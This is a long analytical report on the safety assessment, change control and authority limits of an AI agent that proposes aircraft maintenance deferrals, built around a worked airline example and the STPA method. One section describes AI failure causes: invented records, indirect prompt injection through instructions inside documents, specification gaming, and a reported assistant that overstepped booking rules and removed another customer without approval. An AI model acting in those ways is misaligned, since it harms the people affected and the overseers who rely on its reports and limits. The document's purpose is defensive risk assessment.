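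Assessors are also scarce. ERA (2022) reported a lack of expertise in railway risk assessment and expected more of it to disappear as staff retire. People who understand both maintenance planning and language models must be rarer still. (The method itself is due for revision. RSSB's *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment*, from the British rail industry's safety body, anticipates an updated regulation and a review of the guidance towards the end of 2026.)

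### Whether the agent is a significant change

The regulation's six criteria for deciding whether a change is significant bind only railways, but nothing in them is specific to trains. The aviation and process-safety rules contain no test as explicit. The example airline could apply the six criteria to its maintenance agent as follows.

**Consequence of failure** means the credible worst case, taking account of safety barriers outside the system. For the agent, this is an aircraft that leaves with two defects its minimum equipment list forbids in combination, and then has a third failure in flight. The pilot, who reviews the open defects before departure, is a barrier outside the system. The controller belongs inside the system boundary because the change also affects her work. She now approves proposals that she used to draw up herself. If the airline drew the boundary around the software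 alone, she would count as an outside barrier and the worst case would look milder. With her inside the boundary, a fatal accident is unlikely but credible.

Under the regulation, novelty covers both what is innovative in the sector and what is new to the organisation, and the agent is new in both senses.

The agent makes the process more complex. The old process consisted of a controller, the minimum equipment list and a maintenance system. The new one adds a language model, its instructions, retrieval software and several tools, and the airline cannot inspect the model's internal workings.

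Being unable to monitor a change throughout its life and to intervene counts against that change. The agent does fairly well on this criterion because software can log every proposal and the airline can stop the agent at any time. The weakness is that a supplier could alter the model without telling anyone.

The decision to use the agent can become harder to reverse over time. On the first day, the airline can return to manual planning within hours. Two years later, going back could be slow and error-prone if there are fewer controllers and none has recently drawn up a plan unaided.

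**Additionality.** The airline must also count recent safety-related changes to the same system that it assessed individually and judged not significant. This matters a great deal for updates but little for the first approval, unless the airline has just made another change, such as cutting the night shift in maintenance control.

The regulation sets no weights or pass mark for these criteria, although guidance from Britain's Office of Rail and Road has an annex on determining significance. The agent is a significant change because of its consequence, novelty and complexity. Good logging and a stop button do not offset these, because they limit how long a fault can last, and a single wrong deferral can contribute to an accident. A railway that used the agent to plan train maintenance should therefore appoint an assessment body. The airline has no such duty under Part 5 or Annex 19, but it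 would be wise to have someone outside the project check its assessment.

A controller's approval of every output is a good reason to skip the full process for a tool that only finds the right page of the minimum equipment list for the controller to read, but a weaker one for an agent that fills in the category, the date and the restrictions 200 times a day. The airline can still run trials without the full process in shadow operation, where the agent runs on live data but has no impact on safety because its output has no effect. The assessment has to be complete before controllers start acting on the proposals.

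The regulation lets the railway show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the new system with a similar one already proven in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. Codes of practice are of little help so far because, as CISA notes, current AI standards are written mainly for office IT. The obvious system to compare the agent with is the manual planning process it replaces, and the agent would have to be at least as safe. Many operators would find that they do not know how often their human planners make an inadmissible decision. Without that figure, they cannot tell whether the agent is as safe, even if they count its mistakes accurately. A few months of manual deferrals are worth auditing before the agent arrives, because its presence will affect any sample taken afterwards.

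### Whether a new model version is a replacement in kind

The process-safety rule exempts any "replacement in kind", defined as a replacement that satisfies the design specification, from the management-of-change procedure. For example, a plant does not need to follow the procedure when it replaces a failed pump with another that meets the same specification. The handbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* quotes an American standard for safety systems that explains the term as "like for like". If a new model version counted as a replacement in kind, a plant could install it without any assessment.

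There is a reasonable case for the exemption. The definition requires the replacement to meet the specification but not to be identical, and pumps from two manufacturers also differ inside. A new model version takes the same text as input, calls the same tools, can pass the same acceptance tests and may well make fewer mistakes. If every version needs a fresh assessment, operators will put off upgrades and keep running old versions with known faults, which is no safer.

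The weakness in this argument is that it needs a specification. A pump's data sheet gives its flow, pressure, temperature range and materials, and engineers know from long experience that these properties largely determine whether the pump will do its job. An agent that reads free text has no equivalent list. Acceptance tests are a substitute, but a new version could pass all of them and still handle some rare defect differently. OSHA gives the example of a maintenance department that changes a valve from steel to brass. The brass valve would presumably open and close properly in a quick test, but OSHA says somebody needs to evaluate how this subtle change affects operating procedures.

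Comparing the new version to a new planner who takes over a colleague's desk helps less than it seems to. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes in *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery* that, under a 2009 OSHA memorandum, staffing changes can themselves require management of change. The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person, because doing so blurs who is responsible and gives the false impression that AI malfunctions in the ways people do.

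A new model version is therefore a change, and the exemption should cover little more than moving the same version and settings to a new server. An operator that wants to use the exemption more widely can narrow the model's job. Suppose the model only matches the pilot's note to an entry in the minimum equipment list, and ordinary software looks up the category and calculates the repair date. The specification is then short and nearly complete, and a test on 2,000 past notes with known answers would be strong evidence that a new model satisfies it.

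An operator that treats a new version as a change need not repeat the whole original assessment. For a minor and well-understood change, OSHA suggests that a checklist and one authorised reviewer may be enough, while a complex one may need a hazard evaluation and approval by the operations, maintenance and safety departments. Under the railway method, if the version in service has a good safety record, it can be the reference system for its successor, and the operator can then concentrate on the differences between them. Those differences are hard to find because the supplier's release notes will not cover operational details such as landing lights.

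### Version control after approval

The airline cannot manage changes it does not know about, so it needs an inventory of everything that determines the agent's behaviour. CISA recommends keeping an inventory of AI components and anything that relies on them, along with a known good state that operators can use to decide when to restore from a backup. At the example airline, each combination of model, instructions, tools, data sources, memory and permissions should have its own configuration number. If the software stamps that number on every proposal, an investigator can identify which configuration produced a bad deferral.

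Some changes need only a regression test, in which staff rerun a fixed set of past cases to see whether the results have changed. Others need a new assessment, in which the safety team goes back to the hazards and decides whether the controls are still adequate. The airline could divide them like this:

| Part of the configuration | Regression test only | New assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Less randomness in the output | Any new model version |
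| Instructions | Clearer wording, same priorities | A new priority, such as avoiding cancellations |
| Tools | Times in UTC instead of local time | A new function, such as ordering parts |
| Data sources | A routine revision of the minimum equipment list | A new source, such as mechanics' chat messages |
| Memory | Deleting faulty notes | Turning memory on, or changing what the software may save |
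| Permissions | Removing an action | Recording deferrals without a controller's approval |

The agent's memory is hard to approve in the same way as other updates because it changes every day, and nobody can approve each note. The airline can approve the rule for what the agent may save, and keep a dated copy of the memory each night so that staff can restore an earlier version if later changes cause problems.

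The additionality criterion is needed because small changes also add up. Suppose the airline accepts any update that raises the rate of inadmissible proposals by at most 10 percent over the previous version. After eight such updates, the rate could be 1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14 times the original. An agent that began with 73 inadmissible proposals a year could then make about 156, even though every update passed. The airline can prevent this with little extra work. It should compare each new version with both the one it originally assessed and the one it is replacing, and repeat the full assessment after a set number of minor changes.

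Testing cannot cover everything, so the airline should release a new version in stages. It might start with two weeks of shadow operation, in which the old and new versions both process the same defects but controllers see only the old version's proposals. At 200 proposals a day, that gives 2,800 pairs of proposals to compare. If the versions disagree in 5 percent of cases, staff have ten disagreements a day to examine, which one experienced controller can manage. The airline could then use the new version on four of its 40 aircraft for a few weeks before extending it to the rest.

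Throughout this period the airline must be able to return to the old version. Switching the software back leaves the deferrals that the new version proposed in the maintenance system, so after a failed release someone also has to recheck every one that is still open.

Temporary changes need the same discipline. OSHA warns that they have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent unless someone sets and enforces a time limit. A typical temporary change to an agent is an instruction, added by an engineer during a snowstorm, to keep as many aircraft flying as the rules allow. Without a time limit, that instruction may well still be in place months after the storm.

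### When the supplier withdraws the approved version

All this assumes that the approved version remains available. Most operators rent access to a model that runs on the supplier's computers, and suppliers retire old versions to free computing capacity for new ones. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24 February 2025 and announced on 28 October that it would retire the model on 19 February 2026, less than a year after release. Once Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail.

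An operator using that model had 114 days' notice. Suppose the airline needs three weeks for regression tests and the new assessment, six for an independent review, four for shadow operation and four for a staged release. These steps take 17 weeks, or 119 days, so the airline would finish five days late even if it started on the day of the announcement. Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice for its publicly released models, and the independent review would still be unfinished by then.

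Keeping a second model from the same supplier as a backup may not help, because both can be retired together. Anthropic set the same retirement date for the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5. Retirement also weakens one argument for the agent's first approval, that the change could be reversed. After the retirement date, the airline can return to manual planning but not to the version it assessed.

OpenAI's retirements in 2026 illustrate a further trap. In November 2025 the company announced that it would remove a model called chatgpt-4o-latest from its interface for developers the following February. That name pointed to whichever GPT-4o version ChatGPT was using at the time, so an operator that built on it never had a fixed version to approve. Operators should use dated version names wherever the supplier offers them. (Detecting changes that nobody announces is a matter for monitoring.)

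The airline could avoid this problem by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and keep. It could run the approved version for as long as it liked, on its own computers or a rented server. But it would then have to find and fix security problems itself, which is a lot of work for a company with 40 aircraft.

Otherwise the operator depends on its contract. A railway at least has a legal reason to insist, since Regulation 402/2013 makes it responsible for risks that its suppliers introduce and suggests contracts as the means of bringing them into the risk assessment. CISA recommends that operators of industrial plant negotiate for details of any AI in a product, information about where the models run, notice when the vendor discovers that the AI can give improper advice, and control over switching AI features on and off. For an agent whose approval depends on its version,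 the airline should add terms that:

- fix the model version and forbid changes to it without notice
- make the notice of retirement longer than the time a reassessment takes, for instance 180 days
- keep the old and new versions available side by side during that time
- let the operator choose the day of the switch.

A small airline will not get these terms from a large AI company just by asking. It may do better by buying the agent through a maintenance software firm or a cloud provider that serves many airlines and can negotiate for all of them. If no supplier will agree to a long enough notice period, the airline should consider this before approving the agent, because at some point it will have to assess a replacement in a hurry or do without one.

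### Approving changes in advance

A regulator can also approve a class of future changes together with the product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices under a power Congress gave it in 2022. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which for AI software has three parts. The first describes the specific modifications the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out how it will develop, test and introduce them, including the criteria the modified device must meet. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications and how the tests address those risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the modifications without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

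Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn in service, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The Act's definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider planned in the initial assessment, so planned changes to systems that do not learn in service should also be exempt.

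Under the EU aviation rules for organisations that manage continuing airworthiness, the authority approves a procedure for lesser changes, and the organisation then makes those changes without waiting for permission each time and notifies the authority. The example airline could reasonably cite this precedent and propose to treat updates of its agent the same way, even though neither the FDA's scheme nor Article 43(4) applies to it.

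The approach works well for changes the operator makes itself. The airline knows when it will revise its minimum equipment list, which kinds of instructions it expects to edit and which tools it plans to connect, so it can describe these changes in advance and set a test for each.

Approving changes in advance works less well for a new model, because the FDA's scheme assumes that whoever writes the plan also designs the modification. A manufacturer that retrains its own image classifier can state which data it will add and what it expects to improve. The airline can only write that its supplier will at some point replace the model with another whose design, training data and weaknesses are unknown, which gives the regulator nothing specific to approve. The problem is more acute for the ambulance service that builds a high-risk dispatch agent around a bought-in model. As the provider, it may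 use Article 43(4), but it would have to determine in advance a change that its supplier has not yet designed.

The airline can get around part of this by specifying what a replacement must achieve. Its plan might authorise a new model version only if:

- tools, permissions and data sources stay the same
- the new version makes no inadmissible proposal in a fixed set of dangerous cases
- controllers have reviewed every disagreement with the old version in two weeks of shadow operation
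- the average time to repair stays within half a day of the current four days.

The condition on repair times keeps the number of open defects between 70 and 90, so that they cannot build up unnoticed.

Approving a plan like this means approving a test procedure in advance, so the approval can be no better than the tests. The plan would be reasonable for a successor from the same supplier that does the same job under a controller's approval. A switch to a different supplier, or any increase in the agent's authority, should still go through a full assessment. The plan also depends on the contract, since the airline cannot run two versions side by side if the supplier switches all its customers over on the same night.

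Finally, the plan has to cover the case in which the new version fails its tests and the old one is about to be retired. A manufacturer whose retrained classifier fails its tests can usually go on selling the old one. The airline may not be able to keep using the old version, and a manager facing the retirement date will be tempted to relax the criteria. It is better to write into the plan that in this case the agent stops and controllers plan by hand, and to keep enough trained controllers to handle 200 decisions a day without it.

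## Finding how the agent's decisions could lead to harm

The airline's safety team has to work out which of the agent's proposals could hurt someone, and how, both when it first assesses the agent and when it checks a new model version. Many engineering methods for this start from a part that fails, but the agent can defer the wrong repair while all its software works normally.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) suits this problem better because it starts from the accident and works back to the decisions that could contribute to it, whether people or software make them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, recommends STPA for agents because their risks often arise between components rather than within one. It also advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive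 tasks. Deferring aircraft repairs is hard to describe as low-risk, so an airline that uses an agent for it has even more reason to do the analysis properly.

### Losses, hazards and who controls what

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the method into four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. For the airline these are death or injury (L1), damage to an aircraft (L2) and cancelled flights (L3). The list can include cancellations because the method allows any loss that matters to the people involved. Including them makes explicit the agent's main trade-off, between safety and avoiding cancellations.

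The analysts then name the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. The airline might use these:

- **H1:** an aircraft departs with a defect, or a combination of defects, that its minimum equipment list (MEL) forbids for that flight (L1, L2).
- **H2:** an aircraft departs with so many permitted defects that one more failure could overwhelm the crew (L1, L2).
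- **H3:** an aircraft stays on the ground although it is fit to fly (L3).

"The model invents a fact" is a cause, not a hazard, so it does not belong in this list. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who write down causes this early tend to overlook less obvious ones later. Negating each hazard gives a constraint, such as "no aircraft may depart with a defect that its minimum equipment list forbids for that flight".

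The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. At the airline, managers set priorities and staffing, the maintenance controller approves or rejects proposals, mechanics carry out repairs, and pilots accept or refuse the aircraft. The agent sits below the controller because she can overrule it. Analysts should still treat its proposals as control actions, because each is a complete deferral. According to Leveson and Thomas, a mistake at this step usually matters little, because analysts find the same scenarios when they later search for causes.

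Each decision-maker in the diagram relies on a picture of the aircraft's condition. The controller keeps hers in her head, while the agent's is whatever text its software has collected. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a study for NASA, raises the concern that pilots and automation could end up with different pictures of the same aircraft. In the maintenance office, a shared picture can be worse, because a controller who reads only the agent's summary has the same gaps in her picture as the agent.

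### Unsafe proposals and their causes

In the third step, the analysts take each control action and look for four ways in which it could lead to a hazard:

- nobody gives it when the situation requires it
- someone gives it when it is wrong, or with the wrong values
- it comes too early, too late or out of order
- it ends too soon or lasts too long.

The last of these applies only to actions with a duration, which a deferral has. Every entry must state the situation that makes the action unsafe. "The agent defers a landing light" is harmless on its own, but "The agent defers a landing light without banning night flights when the aircraft has an evening flight" is an unsafe proposal that leads to H1. The entry must describe the true situation. If the agent's data showed no evening flight, that is a cause and belongs in the fourth step.

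There the analysts work backwards from each unsafe proposal until they can explain it, and forwards until someone gets hurt. For the dead landing light, one complete chain might be:

1. The agent's software copies the flight programme at midnight. At 8 a.m. on 26 January a planner adds an evening flight for the 29th.
2. At 10 a.m. the agent proposes to defer the light with no ban on night flights, because its copy contains only daytime flights.
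3. The controller sees the same copy on her screen and approves.
4. On the 29th the pilot sees the open defect but no restriction, and the aircraft departs after dark.
5. The other landing light fails on the approach, and the crew cannot see an obstruction on the runway.

The hazard begins at the fourth link, and the fifth is the chance event that turns it into an accident. At each earlier link, the analysts can ask what would have broken the chain. Here, either an up-to-date copy of the programme or a rule that takes the restriction directly from the MEL entry would have broken it.

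They must also ask why a correct decision might not take effect. The agent could propose the ban and the controller could approve it, but the office that assigns aircraft to flights might never receive it. The aircraft would still fly at night, and a test of the agent's proposals would not reveal the problem.

| Unsafe proposal | Possible cause | Existing safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on night flights, although the aircraft has one (not given) | Old copy of the flight programme | Pilot reviews open defects |
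| Category C light deferred under category D (given wrongly) | Model matches the pilot's note to a neighbouring entry | Controller compares the proposal with the MEL |
| New defect deferred although the list forbids it together with an open one (given wrongly) | Software fetched only the new defect | Controller, then pilot |
| Repair booked for 6 February, a day after the limit (too late) | A tool changes from local time to UTC | Maintenance system flags the date |
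| Night ban lifted before the lamp is in (ended too soon) | Model treats "lamp ordered" as "lamp fitted" | Mechanic's sign-off |

The analysts should list an unsafe proposal even when a good safeguard exists. Leveson and Thomas insist on this because the safeguard might fail when it is needed, and experience with much simpler software supports them.

### How ordinary software got past the safeguards

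On 21 July 2020, three aircraft of the airline TUI left the UK with wrong weights on their load sheets, the documents pilots use to calculate takeoff performance. TUI had recently upgraded the reservation system that produced the load sheets. In the country where the programmers worked, "Miss" meant a child, so the system gave women with that title a child's standard weight of 35 kg instead of 69 kg. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2021) examined the first flight, a Boeing 737 from Birmingham to Palma with 187 passengers. The system had checked in 38 women as children, and the aircraft was 1,244 kg heavier than its load sheet showed.

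TUI had safeguards. Staff considered the risks of the upgrade beforehand and discussed passengers' titles in training meetings, but nobody connected titles with weights. No acceptance test covered them. A dispatcher spotted the fault on the first flight after the upgrade, and staff began correcting bookings by hand, though not at weekends. Nobody filed a safety report. On 17 July, TUI began using a program that corrected titles automatically, but it worked only on passengers who had not yet checked in, and online check-in opened 24 hours before departure.

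The pilots, who were the last safeguard, noticed that the weight on the load sheet was 1,606 kg below the flight plan and that it listed 65 children instead of 29. The commander thought the number of children was high but plausible, because he had seen passengers change their trips at short notice before the pandemic grounded the fleet.

The AAIB concluded that the flight remained safe. The crew had set the engines to 88.3 percent, and the true weight needed 88.2 percent in that morning's calm air. The crew had cautiously assumed a 5-knot tailwind in their calculation, which happened to offset an error in the weight. With an actual tailwind of that strength, they would have needed 88.9 percent.

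The London Ambulance Service had a far worse experience in 1992, mostly because managers removed safeguards. Its new dispatch software proposed which ambulance to send to each call. According to the South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), the software needed nearly perfect information about every vehicle's location and status. It did not get this information because the radio had black spots, busy crews failed to press the right buttons, and some crews took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to.

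For months, staff had coped by keeping paper records and overriding bad proposals. On 26 October, managers took away the paper, separated the people who allocated ambulances from the radio operators, and allowed only the software's proposals. The software worked the same way as before, but staff could no longer easily correct it.

Errors then fed on each other. With wrong locations in the system, it sent two ambulances to one patient or overlooked the nearest one, which left fewer for the next call. Error messages piled up and slowed the computers, and people who were still waiting rang again. The average time to answer a call peaked at around ten minutes, on a day when the service carried fewer patients than its October average. (Newspapers reported deaths, but the inquiry team noted that no coroner's court had blamed a late ambulance for one.)

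On 4 November the software crashed outright. A programmer had left in some code that used up a little memory each time an ambulance went out, and after three weeks there was none left. A backup server should have taken over, but nobody had tested it with the printers the control room was using.

Both cases bear on the table's right-hand column. A check protects against an error only if it uses different information, and only if the person making it has the time and means to act. The airline should also find out whether introducing the agent removes a safeguard that nobody ever wrote down. Controllers who drew up deferrals by hand had to open the MEL every time, and they no longer have to. (What reviewers miss, and why, is a matter for the design of human review.)

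### Causes that come with a general-purpose agent

A general-purpose agent can fail in all of these ways, and in some that are rare in ordinary planning software. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly warnings from security agencies, often illustrated with invented scenarios. This evidence is enough to justify adding a cause to the list, but not to estimate how often it occurs.

A language model can produce a statement that no record supports. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, agents under strain output invented information and downstream agents accept it as true. At the airline, the agent might state that a mechanic has checked the remaining landing light when nobody has. Once in the agent's memory, the false statement would look like any other record.

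Stale and conflicting records are an old problem, as the London example shows, but an agent can make them harder to notice. Suppose the mechanic's log shows the lamp as fitted while the maintenance system still lists the defect as open. Conventional software would often stop or show both entries, but a language model may produce one fluent answer with no sign of the conflict. CISA and its partners say that a model can also become less accurate when the operation changes and its input data no longer resemble its training data. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that keeps using an old permission because the software checked it only at start-up.

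The model receives the airline's orders and the documents it consults as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction that appears in a document. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that web searches and connected tools can bring in such text. An attacker could plant an instruction in a supplier's bulletin, but the airline should also consider accidents. An old email in the defect history might contain the line "treat all of these as category D until the spring check", and the agent might apply it to today's defect.

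The best-known cause is specification gaming, in which an agent pursues a target at the expense of a limit that nobody stated. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that disables security updates because its task is to keep a system running. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited a real case, reported by ABC News, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it. This case comes from a press report and is very different from aircraft maintenance, but the pattern would be the same if the airline told its agent to avoid cancellations without saying how many defects an aircraft should carry. Developers of AI agents also reported in 2026 that some agents had acted outside their authorised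 scope.

Finally, one model can make the same error everywhere. Suppose five controllers at five bases each have an independent 1 in 50 chance of misreading a particular MEL entry. The chance that all five misread it is 1 in 50⁵, or about 1 in 312 million. If all five bases use one model and that model misreads the entry, all five make the error on the same day. The evidence for this cause is indirect. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a single error can cascade through a whole system of connected agents, and a single software fault spread across the three TUI aircraft. A second agent built on the same model is therefore a poor check on the first.

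### When every deferral is permitted

Suppose one of the airline's aircraft has a faulty air-conditioning unit, and the MEL allows it to keep flying at a lower altitude. The next day its weather radar fails, and the MEL allows it to fly without radar if the forecast shows no storms. On the third day the autopilot fails, and the MEL allows a few days of flying by hand. The agent proposes each deferral correctly and the controller rightly approves it, but nobody has decided that the three faults are acceptable together. The crew then fly by hand at a lower altitude, where there is more weather, and have no radar to detect it if the forecast is wrong.

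The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of defects. An aircraft with n open defects has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could interact, so two defects make one pair, four make six and eight make 28. The MEL forbids some combinations, but the people who wrote it cannot have considered all of them.

A small rise in the average number of defects can hide a large rise in the number of aircraft with many defects. If defects fall on aircraft at random, the number per aircraft follows a Poisson distribution, and the earlier rise from an average of two open defects to four makes aircraft with eight or more nearly 50 times as common. With an average of two, the chance that an aircraft has eight or more is about 0.1 percent, which is 0.04 aircraft in a fleet of 40. With an average of four, the chance is about 5 percent, or two aircraft on a typical day. Real defects probably cluster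 on older aircraft, which would make the worst cases worse.

STPA can handle a build-up of deferred defects if the analysts deliberately include it, which is why H2 exists. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry team described a similar build-up in London's data, where many individually minor imperfections added up to failure. The analysts can define the unsafe proposal as "the agent proposes a deferral when the aircraft already has more than a set number of open defects". Choosing the number takes engineering judgement, but a rule in ordinary software can then enforce it.

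### Ranking hazards without a failure rate

An airline that has only just acquired its agent does not know how often the agent errs. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they lead to, which puts anything that could kill above anything that only cancels flights. At this airline, though, almost every unsafe proposal could contribute to a death. Within that group, analysts can still compare:

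- how many independent safeguards remain
- how long the error could stay hidden
- how many aircraft it could affect at once
- how often the situation arises.

By these measures, the landing light deferred under category D should rank near the top. The maintenance system would accept 26 May as the deadline, so the error could stay hidden for 110 days after the true limit, and it could recur on every aircraft whose pilot describes the fault in similar words. The repair booked for 6 February matters less, because the system flags the date and staff have days to correct it. Scoring each measure from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores would produce a number that could be mistaken for a probability.

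The airline can also count how often a dangerous situation arises, even if it cannot yet count the agent's errors. If six of the 200 daily proposals concern equipment needed only at night or in certain weather, there are 2,190 such cases a year. The agent would then omit the restriction about twice a year if it did so once in 1,000 cases, or about 22 times a year if it did so once in 100. If the airline would add the same safeguard at either rate, it can decide without knowing which is correct.

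### What STPA cannot find

The control structure shows who directs whom, but Leveson and Thomas accept that it does not normally capture physical proximity or the spread of fire. If two deferred items share a bundle of wires, the analysis will probably not show it, so the airline also needs its engineers' knowledge of the aircraft.

Leveson and Thomas also claim that their four types of unsafe action are provably complete. Even if they are, the list of situations may not be, because analysts have to think of the evening flight or the second defect themselves. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. This should help, but no format can supply a fact that nobody involved knows. Analysts at TUI would have been unlikely to think of the title "Miss" as a cause, but they might well have written "the load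 sheet gives too low a weight". That is enough to justify an automatic comparison with the flight plan, so analysts do not always need to know the exact cause to choose a good safeguard.

The search for the causes of an agent's decision often stops early. Analysts can find out that the software fetched an old flight programme, but if the model had all the right text and still chose category D, they usually cannot establish why. They therefore cannot show that fixing the instructions has removed the cause. Where the analysis depends on the model, it is safer to assume that the agent could at some point make any proposal its tools will accept.

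## Limiting the agent's authority and operating envelope

If the agent could make any proposal its tools will accept, the airline should control what the tools accept. It has to set the agent's authority level, which is how far the agent may go without a person. It also has to write down the operating envelope, which is the set of conditions, data and actions within which the agent may work at all. An envelope checker, ordinary software separate from the agent, then checks each proposal and blocks any outside the envelope.

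### Choosing an authority level

*ADMITBench* distinguishes three levels of authority. At the advisory level, the model may explain, set priorities and recommend checks, but may not issue direct instructions to the plant. At the supervised level, it may propose bounded actions for a person to approve. At the constrained autonomous level, it may take only predefined actions, within an operating envelope whose limits it cannot override. CAISO's outage tool is advisory, and the example airline's agent is supervised.

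The right level of authority for the agent depends first on the consequence of an error. The agent can reasonably act alone if the worst credible result is a wasted hangar slot, but a person should approve or perform the action if an error could contribute to an accident.

Reversibility is easy to misjudge. A controller can cancel a deferral in seconds, but that doesn't help once the aircraft has landed in the dark with one light. A mistaken deferral is therefore reversible only if somebody notices the error before the first flight on which the defect matters.

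A shortage of time is a poor reason to let the agent act alone. An airline can hold an aircraft at the gate while a person decides, and the delay costs only money. An ambulance service cannot wait, but a decision it must make within seconds is better left to a simple rule, such as sending the nearest free vehicle, because engineers can test the rule thoroughly and a dispatcher can correct the result afterwards.

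| Proposal | Worst credible result | Time left to undo it | Suitable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a lamp early, in a free hangar slot | A wasted slot | Until the slot begins | Act alone within limits |
| Defer a landing light | A crew lands in the dark with too little light | Until the first flight after dark | Act after approval |
| Defer a weather radar on an aircraft with other open defects | A crew flies into a storm | Until the next departure, perhaps within the hour | Advise |

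*ADMITBench* allows the agent's level of authority to narrow because of degraded evidence, abnormal conditions or site policy, but never to expand on the basis of a claim in the model's output that a broader action is necessary. If the flight programme stops updating, for example, the airline's agent should drop from supervised to advisory until the data return. A demand for more authority in the model's output is not evidence that the authority is needed, because the model can pick up such a demand from any document it reads. The airline should store the level in the checker's settings, where nothing the model writes can change it.

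### Five rules for the airline

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's freedom at any moment by its autonomy level, its permitted actions and tools, and how long it may run before a checkpoint. At the airline, the agent is supervised, may use two functions, and may produce one proposal before a checkpoint. The checker also needs conditions on the proposal's content that it can evaluate. A program cannot evaluate "Do not defer risky repairs", although it is a sensible instruction to give a person.

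The airline might write these rules:

1. **Actions.** The agent may use only the functions that schedule a maintenance task and defer a defect, and may defer only items that the airline's engineers have approved for it.
2. **Data.** The flight programme behind a proposal must be at most 30 minutes old. Dates, categories and inspection results must come from the maintenance system or the MEL, never from emails or free-text notes.
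3. **Legal limits.** The checker looks up the MEL entry itself, calculates the latest repair date, and blocks a proposal that has a later date or omits a restriction.
4. **Accumulated risk.** No deferral may leave an aircraft with more than five open defects, or with more than two that make it harder to fly in bad weather.
5. **Handover.** A controller takes over the defect and plans by hand if the accumulated-risk rule blocks a deferral, if two records conflict, or if the checker has already blocked two proposals for the same defect.

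The data rule follows a principle in *ADMITBench* that trust in evidence should depend on its source, not on the model's description of it. The accumulated-risk rule also has an official basis. EASA's *ED Decision 2014/004/R* (2014) requires the preamble of a master list to address multiple inoperative items, and the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.MLR.105(d)(1) Minimum equipment list* recommends that an operator's own list give guidance on managing them. That guidance is meant for people, so someone has to turn it into numbers before a program can apply it.

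In the first of three example proposals, the agent would defer repair of a landing light to 5 February at the latest, with a ban on night flights, using a flight programme six minutes old. In the second, made at 10 a.m. for another aircraft, it would defer the same repair without the ban, using a copy of the programme from midnight. In the third, it would defer repair of the autopilot on the aircraft that already has a faulty air-conditioning unit and no weather radar.

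| Rule | Landing light with night ban | Landing light without night ban | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Data | Pass | Block, programme ten hours old | Pass |
| Legal limits | Pass | Block, restriction missing | Pass |
| Accumulated risk | Pass | Pass | Block, third bad-weather defect |
| Handover | Not needed | Not needed on first block | Controller plans by hand |

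The autopilot proposal passes every rule that concerns a single item and fails only because the checker also counts the other two defects. The correct landing light proposal still goes to the controller, because passing the checker is required for approval but does not grant it.

The limit of five defects should rarely block a deferral. If defects fall on aircraft at random and average two per aircraft, about 5 percent of aircraft have five or more, so the rule would block roughly one of the day's 20 category C deferrals. If the average rose to four, the rule would block about seven, which would make a slow build-up of defects hard to ignore.

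A plain count of deferred items treats a broken reading lamp like a broken radar, which is why the rule has a separate limit for bad-weather equipment. Engineers could define more such groups with a test that EASA applies when a manufacturer proposes an item for the master list. The manufacturer must add a quantitative safety assessment if the item is involved in hazardous or catastrophic failures that no special procedure mitigates, and if flying without it leaves the aircraft one failure from a hazardous condition or one or two from a catastrophic one. The airline could have its engineers apply the same test to pairs of deferred items, and have the checker hand over any pair that leaves the aircraft that close to either condition.

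### Simplex and its switching condition

Control engineers have long wanted to use controllers that perform well but that nobody can fully verify. Their usual answer is runtime assurance, in which a trusted program watches the system while it runs and intervenes before it becomes unsafe. The best-known arrangement is called Simplex, and it has three parts:

- an **advanced controller**, which does the job well but is unverified
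- a **baseline controller**, which is simpler and which engineers have verified
- a **decision module**, also verified, which lets the advanced controller act or switches to the baseline.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its baseline controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up.

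The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Suppose an aircraft is diving towards a hill and will still be 100 metres above it in one second. The next state is safe, but by then no pull-up may be steep enough to clear the hill. The decision module must therefore look beyond the next state. If the system is in state x, the controller takes action u and a disturbance w occurs, such as a gust of wind, the next state is

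x′ = f(x, u, w)

The module accepts u only if, for every disturbance it has to allow for, the baseline controller could keep the system safe from x′ onwards. Otherwise it switches to the baseline controller immediately, while that controller can still keep the system safe.

In the maintenance office, the agent is the advanced controller, the envelope checker is the decision module, and the fallback is a human controller who plans by hand. The five rules test whether a proposal is acceptable now, but none of them tests whether a human controller who took over later could still manage the result.

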